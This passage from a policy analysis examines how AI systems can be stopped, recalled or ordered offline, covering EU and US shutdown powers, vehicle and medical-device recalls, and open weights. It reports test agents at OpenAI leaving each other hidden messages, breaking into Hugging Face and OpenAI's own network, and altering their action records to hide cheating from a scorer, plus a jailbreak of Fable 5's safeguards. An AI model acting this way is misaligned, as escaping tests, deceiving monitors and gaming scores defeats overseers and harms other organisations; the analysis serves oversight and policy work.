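| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
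| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the alert, so most of the delay was in detection. The alert came eight days after the break-in on 11 July and more than seven weeks after the first warning signs in late May. Someone at OpenAI had detected the problem, but the people who led the response to the outage on 5 July, and who could have stopped the tests, did not know that agents had been leaving each other messages or what this meant.

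The best opportunity to stop the tests was the outage, when the agents overloaded the service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests with the same models, without correcting the behaviour that had caused the overload, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate. A rule against restarting a test until someone has explained the agents' part in the failure might have prevented the attack.

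Hugging Face could stop the intrusion only on its own systems. Its team found the attackers, closed the way in and rebuilt the affected machines, but the agents kept running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. Only OpenAI could stop the agents altogether, because it was running them, but for most of that week it did not know they were its own.

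The attack also grew quickly, so a constant rate of harm would describe it poorly. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that later joined the attack. Forlini reports that hundreds of agents were using one of the first methods of access within hours. Some agents altered the records of their own actions to hide cheating from the automated scorer. A developer should therefore keep its monitoring records and stop controls on systems that the agents cannot reach.

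#### The 30-minute rule and automatic shutdown

OpenAI's monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers when it flags a model's action as misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In May and early July, OpenAI had responded to uncertainty with more testing instead of a pause.

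This is a sensible default for internal tests, where a mistaken pause loses some research time. It would be riskier for the triage assistant, because a mistaken stop can also harm patients. A could adopt the same time limit but roll the system back by default instead of shutting it down.

The 30-minute rule still depends on an alert. OpenAI calculates that its present monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. With the rule in force, that would probably have been early enough to prevent it. But OpenAI improved the monitors during its review, when it already knew what the agents had done, so they may perform less well in a different incident. The monitors also depend on readable reasoning, and AISI found that recent models more often solve hard problems without it.

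The company says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and it repeated this in a letter to two members of Congress on 2 September. For now, people make the decision to shut down, according to Constantin.

Automatic shutdown leaves no time to decide, so the choice of threshold matters more. Suppose Company A's software returns to the previous release whenever the nightly test of 1,000 cases shows 20 or more misses. With a true miss rate of 1%, the average is ten misses, and chance alone would produce 20 or more at most about once in 300 nights. With a true rate of 3%, the test would trigger a rollback on about 98% of nights. Company A can accept one unnecessary rollback a year. It can calculate these figures because it knows the correct answers to its test cases, but OpenAI has no comparable set of future break-ins. An automatic shutdown for agents would need a threshold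 based on past incidents and simulated attacks, and the company would have to revise it whenever the models changed.

### Recalls of cars and medical devices

Other industries have already tried to repair products with software after sale. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, might not prevent misuse. The remedy was an online software update, so drivers did not have to bring their cars in.

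The update reached most cars quickly. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, shows that 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars, or about 90%, had been remedied by the first quarterly report. By the end of 2025 the share was about 99%, with 23,728 cars still not remedied.

It is less clear that the update made the cars safer. The regulator closed its original investigation after the recall and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a 6 May letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine of them, the car hit something or someone in its path. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the regulator found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was off by default in cars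 already on the road, and drivers could change that setting even while driving.

Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because the number means little without the distance driven. To compare crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage before the recall and weekly mileage after it, with and without Autopilot in use. The design of the remedy is a more serious problem. If the defect is that drivers misuse a system, an optional setting leaves much of the solution to the same drivers. A similar question arose in November 2026, when, according to CBT News, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Waymo's software fix for violations around school buses, covering 2,895 vehicles.

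Tesla's update would not count as a recall under the EU definition, because it neither brought the cars back to Tesla nor disabled Autopilot. In the terms used for the triage assistant, it was a new release. The percentage of cars with the new software shows only how widely it was installed, so a regulator should check whether the measured harm went down, as with any release.

Medical devices offer a larger set of cases. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records up to November 2024.

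| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Devices with at least one recall | 60 of 950 (6.3%) |
| Recalls in total | 182 |
| Recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 |
| Recalls within 12 months of clearance | 79 (43.4%) |
| Recalls unresolved at the end of the study | 108 (59.3%) |
| Recalls unresolved for more than three years | 20 |

The share of recalls in the first year was about double the figure for all devices that came to market by the same route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* had earlier found that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 1.2 years after approval. Monitoring is therefore especially valuable in a device's first year or so.

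The number of unresolved recalls shows that a recall can take a long time to complete, although the faulty devices in an open case may no longer be in use. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* identified few AI devices that had been formally withdrawn from the market.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. This association may not be causal, since companies that skip validation may be less careful in other ways. Even so, it suggests that some faults that led to a recall could have been found and corrected before sale, before they could harm anyone.

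Both examples also show that a repair can be missing from recall records. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. NHTSA asked Tesla why its recall did not include two other updates related to crashes the regulator had raised with the company. Company A could replace release 3.2 without telling anyone that the hospitals had missed 48 extra patients. Requiring companies to be able to recall a system is therefore of limited use without change records in which the regulator could find unannounced repairs.

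### Weights that cannot be recalled

All of this assumes that somebody controls the running copies. If B publishes the weights of its model, it cannot disable a copy on a stranger's computer. B can withdraw the files from its website, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The time to stop in the formula therefore has no upper limit.

If A built the triage assistant on an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, A could still stop every consultation, roll back to the last release or disable the assistant in one hospital. A hospital that held its own copy could switch it off. Companies that use open-weight models in ordinary products can therefore meet a duty to be able to stop their systems. A recall fails only for copies whose users do not want to stop, such as criminals, or never hear that they should.

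For those copies, a law can apply before release or place a duty on the companies whose computers run them. A law requiring every developer to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban open-weight models, because no engineering could meet that requirement, even if it were worded as a performance standard that left the choice of method to developers.

Senate Bill 1047 combined the two workable approaches, a shutdown requirement and a risk assessment before release. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so publishing the weights would not have violated it. But the bill also required the developer, before publishing, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon, and to take reasonable care to prevent that harm. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

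The California Legislature also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This duty applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and running a finished model takes far less. A criminal who rented a few machines to run a downloaded model would probably have stayed below the limit, and the duty would not have applied to one who owned the machines. Lowering the limit would cover more criminals who rent machines, but cloud companies would then have to monitor many more ordinary customers.

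Supporters of open weights can point to the Hugging Face incident. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands and the safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. This also meant that the stolen credentials in the records were not sent to an outside provider. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf argues that defenders need nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes.

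Open weights also protect users from a shutdown they consider mistaken. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 led the rankings of accessible models by default during the 18 days in June 2026 when US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. A hospital with its own copy of a model could have kept using it through such an interruption.

These are good reasons to value open-weight models, but attackers can use the same models without the filters, and nobody can recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability in them. The incident shows that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but not that every capable model must be available to everyone. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident, and says its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. Access for approved defenders could meet part of the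 need, provided they are approved before the attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for such access only after the break-in.

It therefore makes sense to apply the duty before publication, with requirements that depend on how dangerous the model could be. A developer that plans to publish weights should assess the model assuming that users will remove its safeguards and that nobody will be able to stop it. The assessment could be short for a small model that summarises medical notes. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the developer could first offer it as a hosted service for some months, while it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. Defenders would have to wait longer for their own copy, and people would still discover some faults only after publication.

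## Who may order a system offline, and on what evidence

A developer that can stop its model within minutes may still choose not to, because the model earns money and the evidence of danger is often disputed. Lawmakers therefore have to decide separately whether anyone else may order the stop. They could require a tested stop procedure but leave its use to the company, or they could let an official order a shutdown without checking that the company can carry it out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off one group of users, but the company had no way to do that.

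### The European powers

Article 20 of the AI Act leaves the first decision to the provider. If company A has reason to think that its triage assistant breaks the high-risk rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the assistant and tell the hospitals. If the assistant also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, A must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A must not wait for proof of harm or an official order. The Omnibus postponed Article 20 along with the other high-risk rules.

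Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, the body that takes unsafe products off the market, must evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority may ban or restrict the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

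Over fifteen working days, or three weeks, release 3.2 of the assistant would cause the hospitals to miss 84 extra urgent patients, so an authority should set a far shorter deadline for a fault of this kind. EU device law has a similar procedure, which may apply instead because the assistant is a medical device.

Article 93 gives the European Commission this power over general-purpose models, such as company B's. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can order a provider to meet neglected duties, reduce risks, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

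Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. The general EU principle of proportionality still applies, but a provider can't tell from Article 93 what evidence would lead to a recall.

On 11 September 2026, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had held this power since 2 August, and Regnier announced no recall. It had already begun using its milder powers, sending formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer as well as for breaking the rules.

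### The American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and would create a power to order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, if training a system took computing power worth more than $100 million.

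These companies would have to be able to stop a system's operation, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in an emergency. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify this by audit or inspection, and Congress would receive a report.

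| | Article 79 | Article 93 | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National market surveillance authority | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Trigger | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | The measure is necessary and appropriate | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Consultation | Other member states and the Commission can object afterwards | Usually a dialogue with the company | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence |
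| Lesser measures first | The company may correct the fault | The company may offer commitments | No fixed order, but the action must be proportionate |
| Time limit | At most 15 working days for the company to act | None in the article | The company confirms compliance "as soon as practicable"; the order has no end date |
| Appeal | National courts | EU courts | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
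| Highest penalty | For breach of a provider's duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Status | Applies, but most high-risk requirements do not yet | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Bill |

For a company with yearly sales of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, the same as 15 days of defiance under H.R. 9917.

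The American bill lets the Secretary act only after an incident "has occurred", so a test showing that a model could attack a power grid would not be enough. The bill mentions credible risks only where it describes what companies must be able to do. But it defines covered incidents very broadly. They include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include three kinds of conduct that need not cause harm: interfering with a shutdown, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitor. Read literally, the definition covers a coding agent that hides one failed step from its monitor, although a proportionate response would be slight.

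The other two proposals are at an earlier stage. On 19 November 2026, three House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the trigger in H.R. 9917, this one would let an official act before anyone is hurt. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the bill's text.

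The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations under which companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would decide on a shutdown. The recommendations are addressed to lawmakers, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. A state order to shut down a whole model would cut off users everywhere, not just in California.

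### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that H.R. 9917 exempts incidents during structured testing, and so leaves out the events that prompted it. The July break-in is a fair test of the bill, though the drafters probably didn't have it in mind. The bill's text is stamped 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. But the sponsors introduced the bill days after that disclosure, according to a report on Lieu's website, and an article there, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), uses the break-in as its main example.

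The first difficulty is whether OpenAI would count as a covered company. The bill covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If this test applies to each model separately, the internal research model falls outside the bill because OpenAI offered it to nobody. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as pre-release. Some partners may already have had access to it, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But a model that first reached customers in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. On this reading, the bill would exempt every new model in its first year, when it is usually most capable relative to other models.

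A court would more likely read "such technology" as all of a company's large systems together. OpenAI would then be covered because of its existing products. Its unreleased models would be covered too if they cost enough to train, because the definition of the technology doesn't require release.

The exemption for testing is harder to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as testing in a controlled environment. The government's lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents escaped, and that a break-in at another company happened outside the test in any case. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define, and that the agents were working on a test throughout. CyberScoop's reading is plausible, but the bill is too ambiguous to confirm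 it.

Even if the government won that argument, an order could hardly have come in time. Nobody connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in until 20 July, so before then the Secretary would not have known which company to send an order to. By that date OpenAI had already begun to stop its test runs. The bill would have given OpenAI 15 days from 20 July to report the incident, and it disclosed its role after one day. An order might still have been useful afterwards to preserve evidence and to prevent a restart before outsiders had checked the repairs.

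The testing exemption has a sensible purpose, because researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. Congress could keep it for events that stay inside the test environment and drop it as soon as a model reaches anyone else's computers. Congress would also have to let the Secretary act on the first sign of an escape, and the bill's 15-day reporting period is too long for that.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

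The only large American shutdown order so far used none of these proposals. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes it as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access by foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
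| 18 June | Four members of the House send the department twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | The department allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. With these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

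Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

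Anthropic could tell which account sent a request, but it could not reliably check the nationality of the person typing. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed a Canadian working in Chicago and cut off an American in Paris. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The government relied on export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department inform a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that the exports will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately,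 and the department need not consult the public first.

American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This explains how an export rule could reach Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. It is much less clear that asking a model a question releases any technology, since the user receives an answer, not the weights. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

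Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the government could not convincingly defend the order by saying that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The same rule leaves out compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. The essay also finds it odd that the department cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict every foreigner. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The doubts about remote access seem stronger, because the order applied to ordinary use of the models and not only to the weights.

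#### What Anthropic disputed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that it had to obey the directive but denied that the evidence justified a recall. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

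David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported result added little to what attackers could already do. It doesn't show what more the same trick might have achieved on harder targets, and Anthropic was testing its own defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts nevertheless supported the company's position in an open letter, according to a Reuters report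 in the Miami Herald.

#### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a small model that checks requests, to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Lutnick then dropped the licence requirement. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, to search its models for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic's own list is longer and includes early government access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help government testers, and significant computing power for government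 research. Anthropic presents some of this as a continuation of earlier work and some as its own proposals, so it is hard to tell how much was given in exchange for the models' return.

### Selective suspension, reasons and appeals

The final remedy was much narrower than the shutdown. The department was worried about certain cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic eventually blocked those tasks and restored the model for other uses. Building and testing the new classifier took part of the 18 days, but an order limited to those tasks might have allowed a temporary measure, such as sending all security-related requests to an older model.

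If the triage assistant had run on Fable 5, the suspension would have affected about 180,000 consultations. Handling them all by hand would have taken nurses about 15,000 extra hours. Company A could have switched to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but it would first have had to run its urgent test cases on that model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check whether a replacement needs fresh validation before they reroute work to it.

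Companies have to be able to suspend service selectively before an emergency occurs. H.R. 9917 would require them to be able to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use. The bill does not mention nationality, and adding it would mean checking the identity papers of everyone who uses a chatbot. An authority could avoid accidental worldwide shutdowns by basing its orders only on distinctions that the company has already shown it can make. Regular shutdown drills could test a few of these distinctions.

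Because the order gave no reasons, Anthropic had to infer from conversations which behaviour to correct, and it had no stated standard for getting the order lifted. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had first given the company a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide whether to restore access.

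A public description of a bypass would help attackers, which can justify secrecy, but the government could have described it in writing to Anthropic alone. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). H.R. 9917 would at least require the Secretary to consult two other officials and report to Congress, but it would not require anyone to give the company reasons.

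A customer, not Anthropic, brought the court case. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It sued 11 days after the models went offline, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Negotiation was faster than litigation, but a company negotiating for the return of its best product cannot easily refuse conditions.

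The appeal in H.R. 9917 would be quicker but not necessarily more useful. A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the petition would be denied. The shutdown would continue throughout. This first review could take up to a week, and the official who gave the order would conduct it. The company could then go to the appeals court, which has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would offer a rapid hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). This is better because the company may not know the government's reasons for the order.

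### How strong the evidence should be

The amount of evidence needed to order a shutdown depends on how much harm the shutdown would do and how bad the suspected fault is. In the triage example, the assistant normally misses two urgent patients a day, and nurses alone would miss six. If an official thinks there is a probability p of a fault that raises the assistant's misses to 26 a day, then leaving it on leads to an average of 26p + 2(1 − p) misses a day, and switching it off leads to six. These are equal when p is one in six, so a shutdown reduces the expected number of misses if p is higher than that.

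| Suspected misses per day if the fault is real | Probability needed to justify a shutdown |
|---|---|
| 10 | More than 1 in 2 |
| 26 | More than 1 in 6 |
| 102 | More than 1 in 25 |

If an earlier release also misses only two patients a day and still works, going back to it does almost no harm. A slight suspicion would then justify a rollback, but not a shutdown. A law should therefore require less evidence for lesser measures, and require the official to explain why a lesser measure would not be enough. H.R. 9917 lists several lesser measures, including slowing a system down and returning to an earlier version, but doesn't require the Secretary to consider them before ordering a shutdown.

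For a cyberattack or a loss of control, the probability would be little more than a guess, but officials can still agree in advance on which observations count as evidence. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has begun to draft a scale for bypasses of a model's safeguards. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique.

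The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests were right. A bypass that worked on one attempt, for many kinds of attack, with abilities no other model had, would have scored high on nearly every measure. With the scale, both sides would have had something definite to argue about in June. But companies that sell models are writing it, so a regulator should set its own thresholds and have someone else do the scoring.

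Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reasonably calls for people to know in advance what evidence triggers a shutdown and who may order it. Because written triggers cannot cover every danger, a law could also add a short general power for unexpected ones. An official might be able to suspend a model for 72 hours on a reasonable suspicion. The order would then lapse unless the government gave written reasons and stronger evidence. Neither H.R. 9917 nor the June letter set an end date.

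### The case for a fast power, and the objections

The power to order a system offline quickly is most useful when harm is growing fast and the company is unwilling to stop or disagrees about the danger. The developer bears all of the revenue loss from a shutdown but only part of the harm from an attack on other people. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, so a process that allows 15 working days would have been too slow to help. The company stopped once it understood what was happening, so the argument for a state power depends on a future case in which the developer knows about the harm and continues anyway.

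There are already grounds to fear political misuse. Rozenshtein notes that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, and that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. These facts don't prove a political motive, since Amazon's finding was real, but without stated reasons or a common standard, nobody outside the government could rule one out.

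The danger would remain without a new law, because officials used an existing law that was never meant for chatbots. A new statute could limit officials if it also closed other routes to a shutdown. H.R. 9917 leaves those routes open, so an administration that disliked the bill's conditions could send another export letter. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process. Days before the export letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with third-party assessments and protection against favouritism.

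Members of both parties complained about ad hoc decisions at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He added that companies now knew the agency had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing them before release. Officials need some discretion when a danger is new, but a voluntary process backed by an unexplained shutdown is close to a licence requirement, without the published criteria and equal treatment that a licensing law would normally provide.

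CyberScoop's article argues that the compulsory shutdown switch in H.R. 9917 would be a weakness, because banks, power grids and water systems will come to depend on AI agents. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison fits only partly, as the article concedes. The developer of a hosted model can already switch it off, and the bill would leave the developer in control of the switch. The new risk is that someone steals the controls or forges an order. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and by calling the agency back on a known number to confirm the order.

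The stronger part of the objection is that users depend on the system. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but does not require it for an actual shutdown order. Congress could easily add that requirement. An order could then keep hospitals connected for a few hours while cutting off everyone else, if the developer had built a way to do this. Hospitals would still need enough nurses to work without the assistant, because a model can also fail when no one has ordered it offline.

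CyberScoop also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American agents that Washington can turn off. The June order already gave them a reason to, because it deliberately cut off their citizens. Published rules on when a system can be turned off, with an independent appeal, would reassure them more than the present situation does, though probably not completely. European officials can't easily object to the power itself, because the Commission has claimed a similar one over models sold in the EU.

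## Checking compliance without prescribing methods

A law that leaves engineering decisions to developers still needs a way to show that a developer has broken it. An inspector can ask company A, which makes the triage assistant, for something that a compliant company would have, and set a deadline for producing it.

| Duty | What the inspector asks for | Clear failure | What remains a judgement |
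|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | The risk file and the hospitals' complaints | The file omits a hazard that a hospital reported months ago | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Version records | A working copy of the release that advised a particular patient | A cannot rebuild it, or the hashes differ from the manifest | Whether a change was big enough to need fresh approval |
| Traceability | A list of all hospitals running release 3.4, within four hours | The list is late or leaves out a hospital | How much A should have found out about B's data |
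| Stop capability | An unannounced drill with a limit of 15 minutes | The last copy stops after 50 minutes | Whether patients are safe after the stop |

An inspector can detect all of the clear failures without knowing anything about neural networks. The inspector can judge the drill by timing it, and can check the list of hospitals against A's invoices, which are unlikely to omit a paying hospital.

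To check the version records, the inspector picks a consultation at random from the log and asks A to rebuild the release behind it. The hashes of A's own files must match exactly. The answers will vary a little because the model generates them by random sampling, so the inspector reruns the 2,000 urgent test cases and compares the number missed with the original result. If release 3.1 originally missed 20 cases, 24 misses in the rerun could easily be chance, but 60 would mean that something has changed. A cannot pass this check if company B has retired the snapshot.

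The risk file is harder to check. The inspector can draw 20 complaints at random and look for each hazard in the file. If one complaint in ten concerns a hazard that A left out, the sample will include at least one of these about 88% of the time. But the sample covers only hazards that somebody has already reported. Someone who knows emergency medicine must judge whether A thought hard enough about unreported hazards, and whether missing 1% of urgent patients is acceptable. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) criticised the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, for requiring companies to manage their risks without making a policy choice about which risks were acceptable.

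Company A could also write its whole risk file the night before the inspection. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Hashes are a simple way to detect backdating. A can send the regulator a hash of its risk file on the day of each release. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but if A later rewrites the file, its hash will no longer match the one the regulator holds.

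### Published frameworks and incident reports

Three American states have laws that rely mainly on publication and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

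New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a closely related law on frontier safety.

An inspector can check whether a company has followed its published framework. If the company promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, the inspector can check the dates. Almost any testing, however, would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing. A duty to follow one's own framework therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, unless the law also sets a minimum for what they must contain.

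The reporting duties have a different weakness. Covino and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, conclude that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably fell below the reporting thresholds of all three laws. They add that even a compulsory report would not have to contain much more than a summary. Public knowledge of the break-in therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

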